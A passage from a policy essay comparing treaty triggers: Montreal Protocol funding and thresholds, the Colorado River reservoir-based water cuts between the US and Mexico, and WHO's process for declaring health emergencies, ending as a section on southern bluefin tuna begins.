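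The parties can also restrict trade to punish a member. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an earlier group of CFC replacements. This was the first such suspension in the treaty's history. Earlier suspensions may have been unnecessary because the threat deterred violations, or because governments had little wish to violate controls they could afford. The available record is not enough to tell which. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement faces no comparable penalty.

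Money also helped. At the London meeting in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs and created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Their participation was essential because growing production there could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

The parties renew the fund every three years, and their decision can be far from a panel's findings. In the latest round, TEAP estimated a need of $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. The parties agreed on $695 million at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That amount is little more than half of TEAP's lower figure and 28 per cent below the record $965 million for the previous three years.

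The gap may overstate the shortfall. TEAP calculated the required reductions from each country's baseline, not its actual consumption. The United States and other donors argued that this exaggerated the need, and New Zealand complained that an earlier overestimate had left a large sum unspent. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group whose main estimates started at $1.23 billion, recommended an amount close to the previous $965 million, as KT Press reports. But the final sum is well below even that, just as more developing countries have to start limiting HFCs.

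### Triggers inside a treaty that runs on a calendar

The protocol also uses thresholds, mostly to decide which countries get more time. Article 5 allows a developing country to delay the controls by ten years if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person per year. A country qualified if it was under the limit when it joined or fell below it at any time in the treaty's first ten years, and it then had to stay under the limit.

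This is a true event trigger, because the parties can determine from reported data whether the event has occurred, and the treaty specifies the consequence. The drafters also anticipated that countries might exploit the delay by increasing consumption to raise the baseline for later cuts. The East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989) printed the original text, which required a country to calculate its cuts from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, "whichever is the lower".

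The threshold's weakness was that it was set per person. A country of one billion people could use 300,000 tonnes a year, about a quarter of world CFC consumption in the late 1980s, without crossing it. The threshold might be a fair way to identify poorer countries, but it did little to limit the total damage if the largest of them industrialised, so the parties needed the fund to do that.

The Kigali Amendment has a provision that looks like a trigger for loosening its limits. Most developing countries had to freeze their HFC consumption in 2024, but ten countries, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, have until 2028. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, the parties asked TEAP to carry out a technology review four or five years before 2028 "to consider a compliance deferral of ...". The deferral is meant to address growth "above a certain threshold in relevant sectors".

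The decision does not specify the threshold, the sectors or how to measure growth. Even if growth crossed the threshold, the review would only have to consider a deferral, so this is a scheduled review worded partly like a trigger. The vagueness may have made agreement easier in 2016, because countries that feared rapid growth in air conditioning got the prospect of relief and the others did not have to promise it. But a government or manufacturer planning for 2028 could not tell from the decision how much growth would move the date.

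The same decision shows that the parties can write a precise threshold when they want one. It offers very hot countries a temporary exemption for three types of air-conditioning equipment. To qualify, a country must have had, on average over ten consecutive years, at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. A footnote specifies the temperature dataset. The decision lists the 34 countries that can use the exemption, and each must notify the secretariat at least a year before its freeze begins.

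The temperature threshold determines which countries qualify for the exemption. India is not on the list, despite its later freeze. The parties also required a review. The exemption initially lasts four years, and TEAP must then assess whether suitable alternatives have become available before the parties decide whether to extend it.

### CFC-11: a violation between assessments

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, had slowed by about half after 2012. Neither the treaty's schedule nor its thresholds had revealed the problem. Developing countries had been due to end CFC production by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero, so its concentration should have kept falling at a fairly predictable rate. The team estimated that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, or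 about 25 per cent, and traced at least part of the increase to eastern Asia.

*Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer* (Shrestha, 2019) also dates the rise to after 2012 and its discovery to 2018. The violation therefore went on for about five years before the parties heard of it. The scheduled assessment of 2014 came too early to detect it. A trigger based on countries' reports would also have missed it, because the producers were not reporting anything. Atmospheric measurements exposed it, but only after researchers had collected enough data to rule out changes in air circulation as the whole explanation.

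The response was much quicker than the discovery. Within two months, EIA investigators reported that foam manufacturers in China had admitted using CFC-11. In November 2018 the parties asked the scientific panel and TEAP for special reports instead of waiting for the next assessment in 2022. Researchers then used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to attribute about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions, roughly half of the global rise, to eastern China. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 average.

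Publicity and Chinese enforcement probably did more than the treaty's formal procedures to achieve this. But the parties already had a clear rule against producing CFC-11, so they did not have to negotiate a new limit. They also had an annual meeting and standing panels through which they could demand an explanation, though none of these could replace independent monitoring.

The parties are still trying to improve that monitoring. In 2024 and 2025 they evaluated possible sites to fill gaps in the global network. They also face a similar problem with HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The emissions that countries report do not match those that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. In 2024 the parties asked for research on the sources, and in 2025 they asked for more analysis. The discrepancy was still a concern when they met in Kigali in 2026.

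### The 2026 assessment

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) presents the newest scientific assessment, whose full report is due at the end of 2026. The executive summary was scheduled for September, before the Kigali meeting. Besides ozone-depleting chemicals and HFCs, the assessment covers stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The protocol's drafters had no reason in 1987 to include such particles in a trigger, but regular assessments let the panel examine how they would affect ozone.

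New research has also exposed a weak assumption in the original controls. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, to make other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that governments excluded feedstocks because they assumed only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The parties had postponed decisions on feedstocks in November 2025. An exemption that industry relies on lasts until the parties agree to end it, even if scientists have already revised the estimate behind it.

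Recent measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole also show how a single year's reading can mislead. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. An unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, had prolonged the ozone loss in 2026, not a return of ozone-depleting chemicals. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if those chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. If the treaty had tied its controls to the yearly size of the hole, the weather might have led the parties to relax them after 2025 and tighten them again a year later.

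## The Colorado River: water cuts set by the level of a reservoir

Under Minute 323, an agreement between the United States and Mexico, the amount of Colorado River water that Mexico receives each year depends on a single forecast of the level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. The governments announced the first shortage in August 2021, and since then the agreed cuts have taken effect each January without new negotiations. But the cuts were too small for the drought, so both countries also had to negotiate larger savings.

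A 1944 treaty entitles Mexico to 1.5 million acre-feet of the river's water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada normally share another 7.5 million. In an "extraordinary drought", the treaty lets the United States reduce Mexico's water in the same proportion as consumption by its own users. But the treaty does not define such a drought, as an official explained at a meeting (Colorado River Board of California, 2026). The cuts therefore had no set threshold, and the treaty named nobody to decide whether a drought qualified.

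The International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC), a joint agency founded in 1889, fills gaps like this with supplementary agreements called minutes, which both governments must approve. It concluded Minute 323 in September 2017, to run until the end of 2026.

### The schedule of cuts and extra deliveries

The table lists every step in IBWC's *Minute No. 323* (2017), in acre-feet a year. The last column is the total of the cuts and savings planned for American users.

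| Forecast level of Lake Mead on 1 January (feet above sea level) | Change in Mexico's delivery | Mexico's further savings | Mexico's total | US cuts and savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any level, if the dam must release floodwater** | +200,000 | – | +200,000 | – |
| **1,200 or above** | +80,000 | – | +80,000 | – |
| **1,170 to 1,200** | +55,000 | – | +55,000 | – |
| **1,145 to 1,170** | +40,000 | – | +40,000 | – |
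| **1,090 to 1,145** | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| **1,075 to 1,090** | 0 | 41,000 | −41,000 | 200,000 |
| **1,050 to 1,075** | −50,000 | 30,000 | −80,000 | 533,000 |
| **1,045 to 1,050** | −70,000 | 34,000 | −104,000 | 617,000 |
| **1,040 to 1,045** | −70,000 | 76,000 | −146,000 | 867,000 |
| **1,035 to 1,040** | −70,000 | 84,000 | −154,000 | 917,000 |
| **1,030 to 1,035** | −70,000 | 92,000 | −162,000 | 967,000 |
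| **1,025 to 1,030** | −70,000 | 101,000 | −171,000 | 1,017,000 |
| **Below 1,025** | −125,000 | 150,000 | −275,000 | 1,100,000 |

When the lake is low, Mexico permanently loses the water in the second column. It leaves the savings in Lake Mead and can take them back later, minus evaporation, for example when the forecast reaches 1,110 feet. Savings start at 1,090 feet, so the lake has to rise 20 feet above that level before Mexico can count on getting its water back, a gap known as hysteresis. The cuts in the second column have no such gap and end as soon as the forecast for January is above 1,075 feet.

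When the lake is high enough for extra deliveries, Mexico receives them only if American users in the Lower Basin also have extra water available.

Mexico agreed to the savings on the further condition that the United States put a matching drought plan into effect. The American plan followed in 2019, and IBWC's *Joint Report of the Principal Engineers* (2019) supplied the working details that July.

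The percentage cuts are close to equal but do not quite follow the treaty's rule of proportion. In the first shortage step, between 1,050 and 1,075 feet, Mexico gives up 5.3 per cent of its normal supply and American users in the Lower Basin give up 7.1 per cent. Below 1,025 feet, Mexico gives up 18.3 per cent and the American users 14.7 per cent.

### From an August forecast to a January cut

The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that operates the dams, publishes a forecast called the 24-Month Study every month. The August edition determines the following year's deliveries. The IBWC requests it, passes it to Mexico's water authority and announces the result in both countries.

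The August 2023 edition forecast that Lake Mead would stand at 1,065.27 feet on 1 January 2024, within the first shortage step, according to IBWC's *2024 Colorado River Water Delivery Reductions* (2023). Mexico therefore lost 50,000 acre-feet and had to save another 30,000, which lowered its delivery from 1,500,000 acre-feet to 1,420,000. The governments had agreed on these amounts six years earlier, so nobody had to negotiate them in 2023. Farmers in the Mexicali Valley, just south of the border, had over four months to plan for the smaller supply.

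Using a forecast can shorten the response lag to weeks. If the August study correctly predicts that the lake will fall below a threshold in December, the cut takes effect in January. But the trigger also depends on the calendar, because only one reading a year counts. If the lake unexpectedly falls below a threshold in September, the drop isn't counted until the next August study, and the cut takes effect the following January, about 16 months after the crossing.

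Forecasts can also be slightly wrong, which matters near a threshold. Central Arizona Project's *Lake Mead Contribution Summary Table* (2023) includes savings for a year when the lake was actually above 1,090 feet on 1 January, so the savings step would not have applied on the actual reading. Such errors usually have a small effect, because crossing most thresholds changes Mexico's supply by less than 3 per cent, although falling below 1,025 feet reduces it by another 7 per cent.

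The Minute also contains a threshold that leads only to a meeting. If the reservoir is forecast to be at 1,045 feet or lower in January, the commission must discuss whether both countries need larger reductions. The drafters wrote in the Minute that its plan and the American one "may be insufficient" to keep the reservoirs from reaching critically low levels.

### The record from 2022 to 2026

The August forecasts put the lake in the first shortage step in four of the five years:

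| Year | Forecast level on 1 January (feet) | Mexico's cut | Mexico's savings | US cuts and savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2022** | 1,050 to 1,075 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 533,000 |
| **2023** | 1,045 to 1,050 | 70,000 | 34,000 | 617,000 |
| **2024** | 1,065.27 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 533,000 |
| **2025** | 1,062.32 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 533,000 |
| **2026** | 1,050 to 1,075 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 533,000 |

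IBWC (2022) gives the deeper cut for 2023, and IBWC's *2025 Colorado River Water Allocations* (2024) gives the forecast of 1,062.32 feet for 2025. The cuts increased for 2023 and eased a year later, after a snowy winter had raised the lake.

Mexico could hardly have avoided the cuts, because the water reaches it from American dams. Mexico orders water through the IBWC, the Bureau of Reclamation releases it upstream, and Mexico diverts it at a dam on the border. To apply a cut, the United States only has to accept a smaller order. Mexico's compliance is therefore weak evidence of whether a country would obey an automatic cut that it had to impose on itself.

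The immediate hardship is also smaller than the announced cuts suggest. Mexico can keep unused water in Lake Mead as a reserve, and until the end of 2026 the Minute let it draw on this reserve to offset the permanent cuts. Mexico can also reclaim its savings, but only after the reservoir recovers, which may not happen soon.

The problem was the size of the steps. In July 2022, Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, then its lowest level since it first filled in the 1930s, while the first shortage step was in effect. The lake is usually lower in summer than in January, so the August forecast was not necessarily wrong by the whole difference. Still, users were taking out too much water. Early in 2023, six of the seven American states on the river proposed making the deepest savings whenever the lake was below 1,050 feet, instead of 1,025.

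The two countries then negotiated Minute 330. Mexico agreed to save 400,000 acre-feet between 2023 and 2026 on top of its existing obligations, according to IBWC (2024), while the United States was to save about 3 million. Over the same four years, the schedule required 344,000 acre-feet from Mexico and about 2.2 million from American users. The emergency savings were therefore larger than the automatic ones in both countries.

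They also took longer to arrange. Minute 330 entered into force in April 2024, 21 months after the record low, although its savings period had started in 2023. By then the lake had partly recovered, but the governments had been lucky with the weather. Another dry winter could have made the delay much more harmful.

The gap between the schedule and the actual savings was even wider for 2026. IBWC's *2026 Colorado River Water Allocations Announced for the United States and Mexico* (2025) put American cuts and savings at about 1.3 million acre-feet. The schedule required only 533,000, and even its bottom step would have required no more than 1.1 million. Mexico's allocation was 1,352,595 acre-feet, a reduction of about 147,000, close to what the schedule would have required if the reservoir's forecast level had been between 1,040 and 1,045 feet. Negotiators in both countries had concluded that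 the automatic steps started too late or were too small.

The lake kept falling anyway. The Spokesman-Review's *Lake Mead, the nation's largest reservoir, hits record low water level* (2026) reports a new record low of 1,040.5 feet on 7 August 2026. The first shortage step was still in force and would remain so until January.

The lowest forecast for 2027 had dropped by more than 20 feet in five months, nearly the whole height of the first shortage step. In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation expected the lake to bottom out at 1,036.5 feet in November 2027 (Halaly, 2026, *Lake Mead’s projected record low gets even lower*). By June it expected a low of 1,015.77 feet in July 2027 (Boulder City Review, *Lake Mead’s slow demise just sped up in latest federal study*). The worst snow season on record was a major cause. Eric Kuhn, a former manager of a water district in Colorado, thought the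 forecasters had also become more cautious.

An automatic rule can therefore work exactly as written and still fail to keep up with changes in its indicator. Lake Mead could fall a long way between August readings, and the schedule had no further steps below 1,025 feet. The June forecast included a level of 1,011.74 feet in May 2028, at which Minute 323 would have required no larger cuts than at 1,024 feet. If the lake fell to 895 feet, it could no longer send any water downstream. Annual readings with fixed steps might be fast enough for a slowly drying river, but the drafters needed either larger steps or a rule for adding more.

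### Why both countries accepted the readings

The level of a lake is easy to measure and difficult to hide. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Lake Mead at Hoover Dam, End of Month Elevation (Feet)* is a public record that goes back to 1935. The bureau is a US agency, and its forecast depends on assumptions about snow, inflow and demand, so Mexico has to trust it to some extent. But the United States sends Mexico the forecast every month, so a suspicious change in August would stand out.

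The United States also has little to gain from issuing a false forecast, because its own users share the cuts. If the bureau lowered its estimate just enough to move from the first shortage step to the next, Mexico would give up another 24,000 acre-feet, but American users would give up another 84,000.

The cuts fall unevenly within the United States. Arizona was responsible for 192,000 of the 200,000 acre-feet of American savings in the first two steps, according to Central Arizona Project. Arizona therefore has good reason to check the bureau's work, while a state that bears almost none of the cuts may care more about protecting the reservoir.

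Stopping a party from changing the lake itself is harder. Lake Mead receives most of its water from Lake Powell, a large reservoir upstream, and the Bureau of Reclamation controls the flow between them. In April 2026, the bureau announced that it would cut releases from Lake Powell by 1.48 million acre-feet through September to protect that reservoir. KTNV's *Lake Mead water levels could hit record lows again this summer* (2026) quotes officials acknowledging that this would "accelerate the downstream decline" of Lake Mead. An accurate reading can therefore reflect a policy decision as well as the drought. There is no sign that the bureau acted to reduce Mexico's deliveries, but an indicator that covered both reservoirs would have been less sensitive to transfers between them.

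Minute 323 provides some protection against this. When shortage cuts apply, the United States must give Mexico information on the natural causes of the low forecast. Mexico cannot withdraw water from its reserve if that would push the lake into a shortage step. Users can legitimately avoid a cut by leaving more water in the lake, which is the purpose of the agreement.

The possibility of gains probably helped too, since Mexico accepted cuts in dry years alongside a right to recover savings and receive extra water when the lake was high. But the lake never rose high enough after 2021 for Mexico to receive extra deliveries under the Minute.

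Carlos de la Parra, an informal adviser to Mexico's negotiators, gives more credit to the commission than to the formula. In KUNC's *U.S. and Mexico sign new deal for sharing Colorado River water* (2026), he cites the time officials from both countries spend together inspecting canals and dams. This is plausible, since the commission agreed on emergency savings when the formula fell short. Even without a commission, though, both countries would have an interest in keeping water in Lake Mead, because if it falls far enough, nobody can deliver Mexico's full allocation, whatever the treaty requires.

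### A fixed cut for 2027 and 2028

Minute 323 and the main American rules for the river expire on 31 December 2026. The seven American states tried for years to agree on new domestic rules and failed. On 21 August 2026 the federal government imposed its own, which National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) summarises. They cut the Lower Basin's supply by 1.25 million acre-feet in both 2027 and 2028 and also require its states to conserve and store at least 700,000 acre-feet. A broader framework lasts until 2036, with new operating guidelines every two years.

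Twelve days later, Mexico and the United States signed Minute 334, which reduces Mexico's deliveries by 250,000 acre-feet in each of the two years. This is twice the deepest permanent cut in Minute 323 and nearly as much as that agreement's deepest cut and savings combined. Each side now gives up one sixth of its normal supply, so the cuts follow the 1944 rule of proportion more closely than the old schedule did.

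The governments have largely replaced an event trigger with a scheduled review, so the cut no longer changes automatically with the lake's level. If forecasts worsen, the parties will consult on further reductions for 2028, according to WaterWorld's *U.S., Mexico agree to Colorado River operating measures through 2028* (2026). If forecasts show that the lake could reach 1,125 feet, the commission will discuss procedures for giving Mexico more water. Neither event commits the parties to a particular amount. They will have to negotiate again before the agreement expires at the end of 2028.

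This makes sense after 2026. When forecasts move by 20 feet in five months, negotiators may prefer to start with a deep cut rather than argue over new thresholds. A fixed amount also lets users plan for two years, as Jennifer Pitt of the conservation group Audubon emphasised to KUNC. (Audubon takes part in the agreement's environmental programme, so Pitt is not a neutral judge.) But if the lake drops sharply in 2027, the governments will again have to negotiate during an emergency.

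For Mexican users, the change from 2026 is smaller than the headline suggests, because the emergency savings had already reduced the supply. Before any use of the reserve, Mexico's allocation falls by about 103,000 acre-feet, to 1.25 million. That is still a serious loss for farmers. El Universal's *Tratado de Aguas con EU reduce el suministro* (2026) reports an estimate by Alfonso Cortez, who directs the Mexicali branch of the research institute El Colegio de la Frontera Norte. He estimated that the cut, together with Mexico's reallocation of water from farms to cities, could affect about 40,000 hectares.

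The American cuts are less secure. On 24 August Nevada sued to overturn the federal rules, arguing that the government had misapplied the law of the river and failed to consider reasonable alternatives. If a court suspends those rules, Mexico could have a fixed cut while the American cuts it was meant to match are in dispute.

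## Health emergencies: a trigger that depends on expert judgement

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set out what governments must do when a disease threatens to cross borders. Their main trigger is a decision by the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), made without a numerical threshold, that an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" (an international emergency, for short). The Director-General usually hears from a committee of experts first. In recent outbreaks, the decision has taken between two days and almost a year. A declaration leads to advice that governments are free to ignore.

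### How an outbreak becomes an emergency

A government that finds a worrying outbreak on its territory assesses it with four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which *Global Public Health Security* lists:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a significant chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant chance that other countries will restrict trade or travel because of it?

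If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, notification depends on the judgement of officials, who know that a report may reduce their country's trade and tourism.

Under the current text of the regulations, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), WHO can also start the process itself by following up reports from other sources. The government concerned then has 24 hours to reply.

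Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether an event is an emergency. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the affected government. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General puts the question to an Emergency Committee and picks its members from WHO's lists of experts. The affected country may nominate a member and argue its case, but it cannot delay the meeting to do so. The committee only gives advice, so the Director-General can declare an emergency even if both the experts and the affected government object. At the climate conferences, by contrast, a few countries can block a decision.

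The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, such as screening departing travellers for fever. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice". In early 2020, many governments restricted travel from China although WHO had advised against it. A government that turns travellers away without a recommendation to do so must tell WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

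A declaration changes some legal duties, mostly WHO's own. WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other supplies, and it may share information that governments gave it in confidence. Governments' firmest obligation is to report an outbreak, and they largely decide for themselves what to do after a declaration. On the Colorado River, by contrast, a low forecast led to compulsory cuts.

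### Recommendations that expire by default

Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly (WHO's annual meeting in May) after the emergency was declared. Recommendations for an emergency declared in April can therefore last about 13 months, and those for one declared in June about 23.

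This puts the burden on whoever wants the measures to continue. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the exemption for chemicals used as raw materials lasts until the parties agree to end it. The three-month limit also guarantees regular reviews during an emergency. In the Ebola epidemic of 2026, WHO issued its first recommendations on 22 May and a new set in late August, after the *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (WHO, 2026). A third set followed on 25 November, according to dpa-AFX's *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026).

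But only the recommendations expire, while the emergency itself continues until the Director-General ends it. WHO has also not kept to the outer limit on recommendations. It declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still extending its recommendations in 2025, eleven assemblies later. Governments had little reason to object, since the recommendations did not bind them. They would probably watch the deadline more closely if an expensive obligation depended on it.

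### From first report to declaration

| Outbreak | Reported | Emergency declared | Time taken | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ebola, West Africa** | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 4½ months | In favour at its first meeting |
| **Ebola, eastern Congo** | August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | Nearly a year | Against three times, then in favour |
| **COVID-19** | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | Split, then in favour a week later |
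| **Mpox** | May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 11 weeks | Against in June, then 9 to 6 against in July |
| **Ebola, Congo and Uganda** | 15 May 2026 (laboratory confirmation) | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | In favour, after the declaration |

The process can be even quicker. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO convened the committee and declared an emergency on the same day, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*.

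The delay in West Africa came before the committee met. WHO did not convene the committee until August 2014, when the outbreak had passed 1,700 cases, and the committee then immediately supported a declaration. The Regulations give the Director-General 48 hours to reach agreement with an affected government, but they set no deadline for starting those talks.

*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020) is an account by one of the committee's 15 members. The members were divided when they first met, on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited to declare an emergency. By the time the committee met again on 30 January and he declared one, confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to more than 7,000. Some of that increase came from testing catching up with earlier infections, but a week was still a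 long delay in an outbreak growing that fast.

When the committee next split, in July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but Tedros declared one anyway. In 2026 he did not wait for the committee. The text of the Regulations barely changed on this point, so much of the difference in speed seems to come from how he chose to use his powers.

The two Congolese Ebola outbreaks show how much the outcome can vary. In June 2019, the committee declined for the third time to recommend a declaration, although there had been more than 2,000 cases and the virus had just reached Uganda. The committee called the Ugandan cases "not unexpected", according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*. In May 2026, WHO declared an emergency after eight confirmed cases in Congo and two in Uganda, and cited the Ugandan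 cases as proof of international spread.

There were good reasons to be more worried in 2026. The outbreak involved Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains that eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many cases were going undetected. But these reasons can't explain why the committee discounted spread to Uganda in 2019, since the criterion on international spread does not depend on whether the spread was expected.

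In a 2020 article in *BMJ Global Health*, Lucia Mullen and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks. They recorded which of the three legal criteria each statement relied on and how it explained the decision. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and that many statements did not make clear which criteria an outbreak had met. A committee might reason carefully and then write a poor statement, but governments see only the statement, so they cannot easily tell whether a delay came from honest uncertainty or political pressure.

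Complaints have continued since then. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, a 2026 paper on African health security, reports that critics have often questioned the committees' composition, procedures and use of the criteria. It supports a separate system that lets the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declare a continental emergency. A second body with this power makes it harder for one hesitant official to delay a declaration, although the two bodies could contradict each other.

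### The pandemic emergency tier and the 2026 epidemic

Until recently the Regulations had a single level of alarm, which covered both a regional Ebola outbreak and COVID-19. Amendments that governments adopted in June 2024 added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency", in force for most countries since 19 September 2025. (Amendments to the Regulations bind every country that does not reject them by a deadline, in this case ten months, so they avoid the slow ratification that most treaty amendments need.)

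A pandemic emergency is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions, none of which sets a numerical threshold. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action across the whole of government and society. A high risk is enough to meet any of the first three conditions, so the Director-General can act before the damage occurs.

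Whenever the Director-General declares an international emergency, he must now also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. He first made this decision in May 2026, when he determined that the Ebola epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. WHO rated the risk from the epidemic as high for the region and low for the world.

The new tier may not change much. The main provisions on recommendations, assistance and access to medical supplies apply to every international emergency, "including a pandemic emergency", so the higher declaration sends a stronger signal but adds few obligations for governments. It may still help if it lets WHO declare ordinary emergencies sooner without suggesting that the next COVID-19 has begun.

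The 2026 declaration was early by past standards. In remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May, Tedros confirmed that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the committee. He cited the need for urgent action and had consulted both countries' health ministers. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. The formal recommendations followed three days later in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) and covered matters such as contact tracing, safe burials and exit screening. They did not include suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. WHO had published interim advice with the declaration, so governments had guidance during the five days before the formal recommendations.

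The epidemic still became the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counts 11,613 confirmed cases in Congo by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reports that cases and deaths rose about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic, when WHO took months to declare an emergency.

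The early declaration may still have helped, since nobody knows how the epidemic would have gone without it. Armed conflict kept medical teams away from some areas, and some health workers reportedly went unpaid from August, which led to strikes. The two-day figure also understates the delay, because it counts only from laboratory confirmation and the virus had been circulating for some time before that. The declaration could not recover the time lost before detection, and it did not make roads safe or bring WHO much money. The agency's emergency fund had contributed $3.9 million by 20 May.

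Uganda had much better results after the same declaration. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that Uganda postponed a religious celebration that can attract two million people, and that by late August it had detected no new cases since 16 July. Uganda started with far fewer cases and without a war in the affected area, so the comparison is not a fair test of government policy. Uganda's experience does suggest that voluntary advice can be enough when a government is willing and able to follow it.

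### Would a number have worked better?

The 1969 version of the Regulations had a more mechanical rule. It required governments to report cholera, plague, yellow fever and smallpox, and set out the protective measures that other countries could take. In the conference report *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*, David Heymann, an epidemiologist at Chatham House, recounts that new diseases kept emerging for which the rules were of little use, and that some governments did not report cases because they feared economic sanctions. AIDS and SARS both appeared while the old rules were in force, and neither was on the list. The 2005 revision replaced the list with the broader questions in Annex 2, though governments must always report a few specific diseases.

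A threshold based on the number of cases would have had similar problems in later emergencies. WHO declared an emergency over Zika in 2016 because of a cluster of birth defects, when most doctors considered the virus mild. A trigger that counted infections would not have measured the birth defects. Before 2022, Congo had reported thousands of suspected mpox cases a year, so a worldwide case threshold might have been exceeded for years. Then in 2022 the virus began spreading between people in many countries where it had been rare. Nobody could have set a threshold for COVID-19 in advance, because the disease was new.

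Case counts are also less reliable than reservoir levels. When WHO declared the 2026 emergency, Congo had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones in the affected province. Anyone drafting a numerical trigger would have had to decide years earlier which kind of case to count. The government that counts the cases often stands to lose from a high count. If borders closed automatically at a certain number of cases, some governments would stop testing before they reached it.

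These objections are strongest for new diseases, but Ebola was already well known in 2014. By the time WHO acted, cases had passed almost any threshold that experts might have set. The discretion that lets officials respond to unfamiliar threats also let them delay their response to Ebola. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* draws a different lesson from the epidemic, arguing that the Regulations give too little weight to whether a country needs outside help, and that relying on current case numbers risks missing threats before they become epidemics. On this view, WHO needed to use its judgement earlier and on better evidence.

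Some research supports making the rules more precise without automating them. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) examined the criteria governments use to decide what to report, and concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve the results. Heymann thus criticises the old disease list but also wants tighter criteria than the ones that replaced it. These positions are compatible because a rule can specify what officials must consider without limiting them to diseases its drafters knew about.

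A numerical threshold could also be used to require a decision without determining the outcome. The Colorado River agreement requires the two countries to meet to discuss larger cuts when a reservoir reaches a set level. The Regulations could similarly require the Director-General to convene the committee once a known disease passed a certain number of cases. With a threshold of 500 Ebola cases, the committee would have met weeks earlier in 2014. The threshold would not have helped in 2019, when the committee met repeatedly and still declined to recommend a declaration.

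## Southern bluefin tuna: a catch formula run every three years

The eight members of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), including Japan, Australia and Indonesia, fish under a single limit on their total catch. Every three years, scientists put agreed data into an agreed formula, and the result becomes the limit for a three-year period. It can rise or fall by at most 3,000 tonnes at a time. This leaves much less to judgement than WHO does in a health emergency. The stock has recovered from about 10 per cent of its unfished level in 2009 to 28 per cent in 2026, even though the limit has risen, but the recovery began before the members had a formula.

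### From deadlock to a formula

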